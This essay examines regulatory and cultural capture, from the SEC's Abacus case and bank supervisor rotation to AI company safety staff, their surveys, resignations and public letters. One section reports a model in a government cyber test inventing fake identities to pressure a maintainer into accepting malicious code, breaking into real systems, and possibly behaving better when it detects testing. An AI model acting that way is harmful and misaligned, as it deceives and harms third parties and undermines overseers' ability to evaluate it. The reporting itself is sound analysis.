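In 2010 the SEC sued Goldman Sachs over Abacus, a mortgage investment the bank had sold before the crisis. It charged only one individual, Fabrice Tourre, a fairly junior employee. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, had wanted to pursue senior executives under a broader theory of liability, but colleagues and finally the head of enforcement opposed him. Kidney later gave his account to the journalist Jesse Eisinger, who published it along with internal emails.

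Kwak's "smoking gun" is an email from Reid Muoio, who led the SEC team investigating complex mortgage securities. Muoio wrote of "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak took this to mean that Muoio sympathized with securities defendants in general and saw them as people much like the SEC's own lawyers, except that they had made one mistake. In another email, Kidney warned colleagues against thinking like the people behind such deals and joining "the Wall Street Elders".

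Evidence like this, from the time and from people who were arguing about the decision, is rare. It fits the identity mechanism well. But Kidney's email records what a dissenter feared, and his colleagues may not have wanted to join anybody. Muoio may have believed in leniency for all first offenders. Showing that he identified with bankers would require evidence that he was less forgiving of people unlike himself. Kwak contrasts the SEC's mercy with the treatment of minor drug offenders, but other agencies prosecute those offenders.

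Kwak also admitted he could not judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. If it would have lost, sympathy for the defendants may have made no difference to the outcome. He concluded only that legal difficulty "wasn't the only factor", and the emails support that reasonably well.

### What Carpenter would accept as proof

Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that scholars have accepted low standards of evidence of capture. Several generations of studies have found that agencies' decisions correlate with what the regulated industry wants, but few could show that capture was the reason. The agency might be representing people it has a duty to represent. It might have a good reason to treat some firms differently, as when a drug regulator reviews a large company's application faster because it already knows the company's laboratories. Or the industry and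 the public might want the same thing on that issue.

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test is meant to exclude such explanations by requiring proof of harm to the public and of deliberate industry action. They compare weaker evidence to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing bitterly with his son a few days before the death. The argument is a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

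One of their examples is an American workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied with it. He inferred that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have survived because the public supported it or because American institutions make any policy hard to change. They accept that researchers can seldom run a randomised experiment on regulation, but they expect scholars who lack part of the proof to be careful about what they claim.

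This standard is hard to apply to cultural capture because it requires someone to act against the public on purpose. A bank may influence a supervisor through friendships that nobody at the bank planned, and an AI company may hire brilliant, likeable people because it wants good staff. If a safety researcher changes their mind because they admire those people, the strict standard for capture isn't met, even though the researcher's judgment may be worse as a result. To find out whether colleagues shaped a belief, one has to ask what the same person would have believed with the same evidence but different colleagues.

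### Critics of the concept

In *Corralling Capture*, an essay adapted from a 2012 talk, the law professor David Freeman Engstrom doubts that the concept of capture can be relied on much. Every claim of capture depends on a guess about what regulation would have looked like without it, and people can present almost any policy as serving the public. He argues that nonmaterial capture, when examined closely, starts to resemble the marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others do not. He is just as sceptical of material capture, because large, scattered groups often beat concentrated interests in politics and he finds little solid evidence for Stigler's theory.

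A possible reply is that ideas do not always win on their merits. *Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines captured regulators as people persuaded by who is speaking rather than by the quality of the argument. A researcher could in principle test for this by keeping the argument the same and changing the speaker, but the distinction is harder to draw in practice because some deference to experts is sensible.

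Engstrom also suggests that scholars looking for capture may have been wrong to focus on the writing of rules, since American agencies have to do much of that in public. He worries more about decisions in single cases, especially decisions not to act. For example, the Justice Department chooses which private lawsuits over fraud against the government it will join. People were filing more than 600 such suits a year by 2011, but until Engstrom built the first large dataset of them, even Congress had no overall picture of the department's choices. The SEC's decision about whom to charge over Abacus was also less visible than rule-writing, and so, by extension, is an AI company's decision not to run one more test.

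Even when an industry clearly gets its way, it may be uncertain whether the public was harmed. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* (The Regulatory Review), Cary Coglianese imagines an industry whose lobbying cuts what a planned rule will cost it from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry is better off than under the original plan but worse off than with no rule. If the original plan would have cost far more than it was worth, the public may be better off too. He adds that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that happen to favour an industry.

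Reiss (2012) objects to the label "capture" because it stigmatises close relationships that may be useful. Industry can help regulators avoid causing unintended harm, so Reiss would replace "name calling" with research into when close relationships serve the public interest and when they undermine it. The point also applies to safety researchers, who could not examine a company's models properly without working closely with the people who build them.

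Karthik Ramanna, writing in ProMarket's series on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, goes further and argues that nobody can identify cultural capture empirically, because doing so requires knowing what the public interest is, and people with different ideologies will never agree on that. Carpenter had suggested regulators who favour the tobacco industry may be culturally captured, but a libertarian would say they are protecting smokers' freedom to choose. Ramanna wonders whether capture is like the teapot Bertrand Russell imagined orbiting the sun, which is too small for any telescope to find, so nobody can disprove that it exists, though that is no reason to believe in it.

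Ramanna's argument works against the strict definition of capture, which requires showing harm to the public. It works less well against Kwak's looser definition of capture as a channel of influence, because researchers can measure whether identifying with an industry makes supervisors more lenient without deciding how lenient they ought to be. The Dutch experiment measured this, but researchers still can't tell whether this influence decided a particular case.

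### Incentives or ideology

Kwak has also disagreed with people who share his suspicion of the banks. In 2014 the law professor Adam Levitin reviewed six books on the financial crisis for the *Harvard Law Review* and concluded that regulation had failed because banks had captured their regulators. The remedies he discussed were making regulators more accountable to politicians, redesigning the agencies, and mobilising other interest groups against the dominant banks.

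Kwak (2014), in *Incentives and Ideology*, agreed that these changes were urgently needed but thought they might not be enough, because they change the pressures on officials but not their beliefs. His best example was Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. The Fed is about as independent as an agency can be, and Greenspan was personally popular with the public, so he had little need to please banks or politicians. Yet he maintained that private parties restrained risk-taking far better than government did, and he opposed regulating derivatives. The Treasury and successive presidents held similar views, and in 1999 the Senate voted 90 to 8 for a law that let commercial and investment banks combine.

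Levitin himself had listed ideological capture as one of the ways banks gain influence, and thought it most apparent at the Fed, so the two differ mainly over how much redesigning agencies can achieve. Greenspan is an awkward example for both of them, because he had argued for unregulated markets since the 1960s, long before he ran the Fed. Presidents selected a man who already held these beliefs. His case shows that ideology can shape regulation without material incentives, but it is poor evidence that contact with bankers produced the ideology.

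Kwak answers that industry money also affects which ideas spread. People often develop ideas about free markets sincerely, he writes, and industry then turns those ideas into political weapons. For example, the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, published a report claiming that new regulations would make the American economy almost 3% smaller. Kwak's account may well be true of public debate, but it makes individual beliefs even harder to trace, since an official could absorb the industry's case without ever meeting a banker.

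### Do losers see capture more often?

If experts cannot agree on which agencies are captured, researchers can ask the people who deal with them. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, did this for 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She gave interest groups that had taken part in the process the same definition of capture and asked whether it applied.

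Groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it. Those that had achieved their goals were less likely to allege capture than those that had not. Yackee suggests that groups may sometimes allege capture strategically, to discredit a rule they dislike.

Losing may also be evidence of capture, since the opponents of a decision that industry really did capture would lose and would be right to complain. Even honest observers would therefore be more likely to see capture when they lost. Disagreement between groups about the same decision is better evidence of bias. They were all judging the same process by the same definition, so some of them must have been wrong, and their mistakes tended to suit them. The study doesn't show whether the losers saw capture that wasn't there or the winners missed capture that was, which is a reason not to rely on either side's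 judgment.

In AI, this suggests giving less weight to outside critics who call a company's safety staff captured after the company has rejected their advice, and also to companies that see no problem. Applying the FDA result to these critics and companies is an inference, though it fits the experiments on self-serving judgments among litigants.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

A better approach is to find cases where chance or law, rather than anyone's choice, decides who does the judging. State-chartered American banks are one such case. Each has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and for many of these banks the law makes the two take turns at fixed intervals. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal supervisors in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

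According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with assets under $10 billion. Examiners visited every 12 or 18 months and rated each bank's soundness from 1, the best, to 5. The main sample left out banks rated 4 or 5, but the results held when they were included.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed those downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital relative to their risks and lower profits under federal supervision, according to *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, a summary by Seru, one of the researchers.

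Because of the rotation, the same bank faced both supervisors under the same rules, and neither banks nor supervisors chose the timing. The study therefore isolates the effect of sending one kind of supervisor instead of the other. If every bank had kept one supervisor, federal supervisors might have issued more downgrades because they had weaker banks. Banks might also have sought out the softer supervisor.

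The evidence is less conclusive about which supervisors were right. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and the failures cost more to resolve, which suggests that leniency delayed needed action. But this evidence compares different states, whereas the rotation compares supervisors of the same bank. A depressed local economy could make supervisors lenient and also make banks fail.

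The study also does not identify culture as the cause. State and federal supervisors differ in staffing, budgets, duties and distance from the bank, and the rotation switches all of these together. The researchers' explanation changed over time, though their main finding barely changed. In the January 2012 version, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. In a later summary, Seru attributed the gap between state and federal supervisors to their resources and to how much they cared about the local economy. He reported no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of industry jobs.

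That negative result is about material capture. It leaves cultural capture open, because two state officials could both be described as "caring about the local economy" and give a bank the same rating for different reasons. One might properly consider what the town would lose if the bank stopped lending, while the other has known the banker for years and has come to see the town's interests as the bank's.

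To isolate the effect of culture, a study would have to vary social closeness and little else. An agency could randomly assign some examiners to stay with one bank for years and others to move on after each visit, with the same training, pay and powers. If the examiners who stayed gave more favorable ratings, closeness would be the likely cause. But they might know the bank better, so the researchers would have to check the ratings against the banks' later losses. The favorable ratings should be more accurate if they come from better knowledge and less accurate if they come from misplaced trust.

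The real rotation is more useful for studying the effects of strict supervision than for studying why supervisors differ. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), for example, treats the kind of examiner a bank was due to receive early in the 2007–2009 crisis as close to random, which lets it use the schedule to estimate how strict supervision affected troubled banks.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give the same test results to evaluators inside and outside the company and compare their conclusions. Any disagreement could still come from the insiders' better knowledge, their shares in the company or their friendships, but not from the model, since both groups would be judging the same one.

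### Where a 38-point gap could come from

Much of the difference between insiders' and outsiders' views may come from who joins and who leaves, rather than from people changing their minds. Suppose the leaders of an AI company believe that the world is safer if careful companies build advanced AI. Outside the company, 40% of people in the field agree. The company hires 100 safety researchers, 60 of whom already agree. Over the next few years, 10 of the 40 dissenters change their minds and another 10 leave. Of the 90 researchers who remain, 70 agree, which is 78%.

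| Stage | Share who agree | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People outside | 40% | |
| Recruits on their first day | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 points, selection |
| After 10 dissenters change their minds | 70 of 100 (70%) | 10 points, conversion |
| After 10 other dissenters leave | 70 of 90 (78%) | 8 points, attrition |

The total gap is 38 points, and more than half of it existed before anybody started work. If departures are counted first, attrition accounts for about 7 points and conversion for 11. Changing the order of the steps changes this split slightly.

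Capture may explain only part of the conversion. If six of the ten converts were persuaded by test results that outsiders had not seen, and four changed their views to fit in, capture would account for about 4 of the 38 points. Even if all ten yielded to pressure, it would account for little more than a quarter of the 38 points. Pressure may also have driven some people to leave, but it did not change what they thought.

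Capture could also work by keeping people from changing their minds, which these sums leave out. Suppose a quarter of the outsiders who agree with the company change their minds after bad news about AI, so that outside support falls from 40% to 30%. If no insiders change their minds after seeing the same news, the gap between insiders and outsiders grows by 10 points, although the company has not converted anyone. A study that counted only converts would miss this.

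### Separating evidence from pressure

A single survey of insiders and outsiders would find the 78% and the 40% but none of the steps between them. To recover those, researchers would have to question recruits on their first day, question them again later and keep in touch with those who leave. Several further observations would help to show why people changed their minds:

- **Timing.** If evidence is responsible, views should change soon after important results appear, and well-informed outsiders who see the results should move too. Social pressure should work with time spent at the company, even when there are no new results.
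- **Direction.** People who follow the evidence should become more worried after a bad result about as readily as they become reassured after a good one.
- **The name on the report.** Researchers could show staff the same safety report with either their own company's name or a rival's on it, chosen at random. If staff find it more convincing under their own company's name, something besides the content is affecting them.
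- **Social ties.** Among people who see the same data, those who work beside the product team should be no more reassured than those who do not, unless contact itself matters.
- **Privacy.** If anonymous answers are more critical than signed ones, some of the apparent agreement is silence.
- **Departure.** If people become more critical soon after leaving, without having learned anything new, pressure was probably holding their earlier view in place.
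- **Forecasts.** Converts who learned something real should predict later test results or accidents better than outsiders do.

Most of these also have innocent explanations. Gradual change can come from evidence, since a researcher may need to spend a year watching how managers handle bad news before trusting them. People who leave may become critical because they quarrelled with their boss. Keeping a view after leaving doesn't prove that it rests on good evidence either, because Kwak expects beliefs absorbed from an industry to outlast the incentives that encouraged them.

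Swapping the names on a report is probably the most informative of these tests, because the researchers control the only thing that differs. But staff may have good reason to trust their own company's testing more, having seen how carefully colleagues do it. Outsiders with experience of both companies could help to check that. The results would also describe only the group, so a study might show that about four of the ten converts had given way to pressure without revealing which four.

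## What is known about the views of safety staff

Nobody seems to have run these tests on AI safety insiders. No published survey appears to have covered the same people before and after they joined an AI company. We therefore can't say how much selection, conversion and attrition have each shaped insiders' views, or even be sure that those views differ much from those of safety researchers elsewhere.

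An insider who moves toward the employer's position might conclude that AI is less dangerous than outsiders think, or might still consider it very dangerous but accept that the company should build it anyway. Some AI companies' leaders warn of catastrophe, so a researcher there could agree with management about everything and still sound alarmed. There is little evidence so far that insiders grow complacent. The evidence fits better with many of them accepting the case for building AI despite the danger, though it can't show whether the arguments or their colleagues persuaded them.

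### Surveys by employer

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared experts by the kind of work they do. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

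| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first three statements, academics and people in industry gave similar answers, and safety researchers were far more worried than either group. Opinions about risk therefore seem to depend more on what people work on than on whether a company employs them. But judging by the averages, only seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry answered. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship in Cambridge rather than a company's safety team, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the views of safety staff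 inside AI companies.

The question closest to the issue of pausing was when people should build AGI. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

Field also found that the people least worried about catastrophe knew the least about safety concepts. Only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field sees this as a reason to explain the concepts better. Learning the concepts may well make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and a course that teaches the concepts may also teach the conclusions usually drawn from them. If so, people could absorb a shared way of thinking from the safety field as easily as from an employer.

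Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers came from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster.

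If working at a company made people complacent, company researchers would probably be the ones sceptical of explosive growth. But self-interest could also lead them to believe in it, because that belief makes a leading company look more important and its shares more valuable. They may also have been better informed, since they used models that outsiders had not seen. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic a year later suggests they were at least right to take faster progress seriously. The interviews covered only 25 people, too few to settle which explanation is correct, and they included AI researchers in general, not just safety staff.

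*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, from May 2021, describes a survey with a more useful design. The questionnaire went to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, to people who studied long-term AI questions at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Including people who had left helps show which views OpenAI lost through attrition. But the survey took place 18 months before ChatGPT, when these companies had far fewer employees and their shares were worth far less. Repeating it now and recording who later joined or left would come close to the missing study.

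Any comparison between company safety staff and outsiders also depends on which outsiders are chosen. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which questioned people at a single event in 2026, disagreed about whether the respondents represented the whole field. One commenter listed other groups that care about the same risks, including those around MIRI and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Company safety staff would probably look captured compared with Pause AI's members, but they might look ordinary compared with researchers who attend the same events and apply for the same jobs.

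### What companies and universities study

Research topics are easier to observe than opinions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from companies and universities. The companies focused more on work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (making models behave as people intend), than on problems that appear once a model is in use, such as bias.

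The companies published fewer papers but had far more influence. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four academic institutions combined. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than the leading universities. After adjusting for topic, a company paper had around a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for an academic paper. This may be because companies do better work, with better models to study. Researchers may also defer to status, citing a laboratory partly because it is famous.

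That influence makes it harder to compare insiders with outsiders. If university researchers adopt the companies' concepts and tests because those are what the field discusses, a survey would find that the two groups agree. That agreement wouldn't show that working at a company has no effect on people's views, because the companies would have shaped the views of both groups. The study found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities but noted that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, so they can carry ideas with them.

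Publications are also a poor guide to what safety staff think. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covered papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and could not include unpublished work. Results may go unpublished because competitors could use them or because nobody had time to write a paper. Managers decide much of what a team studies, so a researcher may spend the year on a danger the company assigned while believing that a neglected one is the most important. Neither study compared company safety teams with independent safety organisations, the closest equivalent outside the companies.

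### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Few recruits to AI companies have written publicly, before starting, about the pressure the job would put on their judgment. Joe Carlsmith is one who did. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets it out.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. According to a summary posted in the comments, he argued that working inside a leading company might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety, though he said he was uncertain about this. He also supported restraint in developing more capable AI and promised to keep thinking independently.

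Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader of the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all. The reader argued that someone who evaluates Claude's character should make sure they won't lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that further training or release is unsafe.

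This is a good objection, because refusing the shares would remove that stake, whereas a modest lifestyle only makes the loss easier to bear. But neither would remove the tendency to take sides that Moore and colleagues found even in people who knew their role was affecting them.

He wrote the essay before he started the job, so it can't show whether the job changed his mind, but later readers can use it as a baseline. If his published views on restraint soften over the next few years, they can look for the evidence he cites and ask whether it would have persuaded him when he was at Open Philanthropy. They would still have to allow for the possibility that he had changed only what he was willing to publish.

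### People who left

The best-known departures were those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. They had jointly led the team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI then dissolved. Leike wrote that the company had prioritized "shiny products" over safety. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, but many dangers of AI were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests that some disagreement inside the company was hidden.

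In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. The largest public reaction to a departure came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in social media posts that 100 million people saw, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making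 this decision alone. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

Coxon's job was to help build models, not to find their dangers, so the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is better evidence of what safety staff think. Hubinger wrote the next day that Coxon was correct, and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

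This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's culture had made its senior safety staff complacent. Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic. If cultural capture has affected people like Hubinger, it has probably affected their judgment about whether to stay.

### The argument for staying

Critics of the people who stay can make a serious case against the belief that a less careful rival would take the lead if one's own company stopped. This belief lets researchers admit the danger and still keep their jobs, shares and friends. No test result could refute it, and staff at every company can use it at the same time. A researcher who learned it from managers and friends would have many reasons to keep believing it and would rarely have occasion to question it.

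The staff who stay also have a serious case. If one company stopped, the others would continue. Somebody has to study the most capable models, and outsiders usually can't examine them before release. If everybody as worried as Hubinger resigned, the remaining staff would be less worried on average, and the company would still be building AI. Several companies can use the argument without contradiction, because nearly all of them can be more careful than the least careful one. Some of the staff who stay also held this view before they joined.

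The argument is weaker when safety staff go further and claim that their own company is the *most* careful. If staff at several companies each believed this, most of them would be wrong. A survey could ask staff at each company, as well as outside experts, to rank all the companies by how careful they are, but nobody seems to have published one. Even if staff did favor their own employer, that would not prove that working there had changed their views, since people presumably choose the employer they trust most.

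### What departures do to the people who remain

A resignation over safety shows that the company's culture did not win that person over, or at least not permanently. Coxon had spent three years at two companies, exposed to whatever pressure exists there. But a resignation also removes a dissenter from the next staff survey or meeting about a release, as in the earlier calculation of attrition. The company then fills the vacancy, and people who share the dissenter's doubts are less likely to apply. A company could therefore keep producing public critics while opinion inside it becomes more uniform.

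Departures also move people between companies. After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, where his criticism of OpenAI no longer made him a dissenter. Through attrition at OpenAI and selection at Anthropic, his move could have changed the average opinion at both companies without anyone changing their mind.

The remaining staff don't always become quieter, though. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. A public resignation may have made speaking easier by showing others that they were not alone.

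Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who have gained power over their employers. The best are so scarce that their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep these researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributed its policy positions to what it was seeing in its technology, and people close to the companies also pointed to a growing political backlash against AI.

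If the employees are right, researchers at OpenAI influenced executives, which is the reverse of capture. But the researchers with this power are people whom rivals would pay very large sums to hire, and many of them build models. A junior evaluator who delays a launch has much less power. OpenAI also fired three employees around the same time for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the dismissals had nothing to do with dissent, they could make other staff more cautious about what they share.

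### An open letter signed by the chief executive

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) covered it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171.

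The letter's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An Anthropic researcher who signed it was therefore agreeing with the head of the company, though newspapers could easily present the letter as a staff revolt. The signatories ask for the means to slow all companies down later, and say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask any company to slow down now, so someone could consistently sign the letter and keep working to make models more capable.

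The letter is better evidence of a shared framing. More than a thousand people at rival companies, from junior staff to executives, endorsed the same account of the problem, in which AI may soon automate AI research, the danger is real, and no company can realistically stop alone. That account suits the companies because it puts responsibility for slowing down on governments. It may also be correct, since companies that compete for customers and staff have trouble slowing down by agreement.

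Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow it down. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models. Other staff may have declined to sign because they thought the letter too weak or too strong, and the list of names can't show how many did.

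It is also unclear where the framing began. Executives could have taught it to their staff, worried researchers could have persuaded executives of it, or both groups could have learned it in the research field before the companies existed. Nobody seems to have traced it the way Rilinger and Li traced ideas about electricity and trade.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios in November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. By her account, the reasoning is that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational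 or even unethical. Supporters compare this with letting cars drive themselves once the statistics show that they are safer.

Mills linked the belief to Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

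Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reported that he opposed giving AI the power to govern but thought letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug was clearly desirable in many cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

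These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amodei described his own opinion, so the report about employees could be true whatever he believes. He also distinguishes governing from doing a task, but a lot falls between the two. For example, an AI that decides which patients get a scarce organ is doing a task and also exercising authority over people.

The report is weak evidence of cultural capture. Mills called the view common inside Anthropic but also described it as a consensus among "some employees". She did not say how many employees held it or whether they worked on safety. Anthropic had also gone public the week before, so its chief executive had good reason to distance himself from an unpopular idea.

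Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who held it thought a handover would be good. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, but if he is right, many employees probably held the view before they joined, which would be selection from a field with a shared outlook. Anthropic could still have strengthened the belief, because a group that already leans one way has few members to argue the other side. Comparing safety researchers at Anthropic with those at universities and non-profits would help to show whether it had.

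### When safety staff criticise their own company's model

If loyalty to their employer dominated safety researchers' judgment, they should describe their own company's models gently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about an incident in the summer of 2026, is a useful test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, deliberately leaving internet access on and testing the model without its usual safeguards. According to the assessment, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

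In one run of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The project did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

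Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted an August statement from Anthropic that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. That statement focused on the testing, whereas the October assessment judged the model. The investigation may have changed the company's opinion. The two may also differ because the company's alignment team published the October assessment, while a company has to protect its reputation when it speaks to the press.

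This counts against simple loyalty, but less than if Anthropic had been free to stay silent. The institute had already disclosed the incident, and it published its own investigation on the same day as Anthropic's. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A mild verdict from Anthropic would have looked bad beside these findings.

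XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two investigations both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Improved training is the more comforting explanation for a company, so questions like this, where the facts leave room for judgment, are a better place to look for bias than an incident everyone already knows about.

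A disclosure in September is somewhat stronger evidence of candour. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, which staff found in transcripts the search had missed while they were gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. They then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed both the incident and its own mistake, though METR was about to receive the transcripts.

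In documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. People who follow the evidence should become more worried after bad news, as they did here. But Anthropic released the model anyway, so the higher rating did the company little harm. A finding that delayed a profitable release would be a much harder test of its researchers' independence.

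Criticising a model is also different from criticising the company. The safety field rewards finding faults in models, and Anthropic (2026) regularly publishes such research, including simulations of harmful behaviour by its own models and those of five other developers. A researcher can do this work honestly and earn the respect of outsiders without ever asking whether the company should be building such models. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence is therefore better evidence of independence than any number of harsh reports about Claude, because it concerned the company's strategy and he volunteered it.

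### Which mechanisms the evidence reaches

| Evidence | Part of the theory it bears on | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys by employer | Total effect of selection, conversion and attrition | No sign of complacency, but the samples are too small to measure a gap |
| Research topics and citations | Shared models, status | Companies may influence outsiders as well as insiders |
| Carlsmith's essay | Beliefs that fit one's interests | A recruit saw the pressure coming, but its effect is unknown |
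| Resignations | Attrition | Pressure failed with those who left, and opinion among the rest may narrow |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Shared models | Staff and executives share a framing of unknown origin |
| Axios dispute | Selection, identification with the safety field | The belief may have come from the field more than the company |
| Unfavourable findings | Identification with the employer | Against simple loyalty, at least where models are concerned |

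This record contains almost nothing about personal relationships. Nobody has published anything from an AI company comparable to Beim's interviews or Segarra's tapes at the New York Fed.

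## Measures against cultural capture

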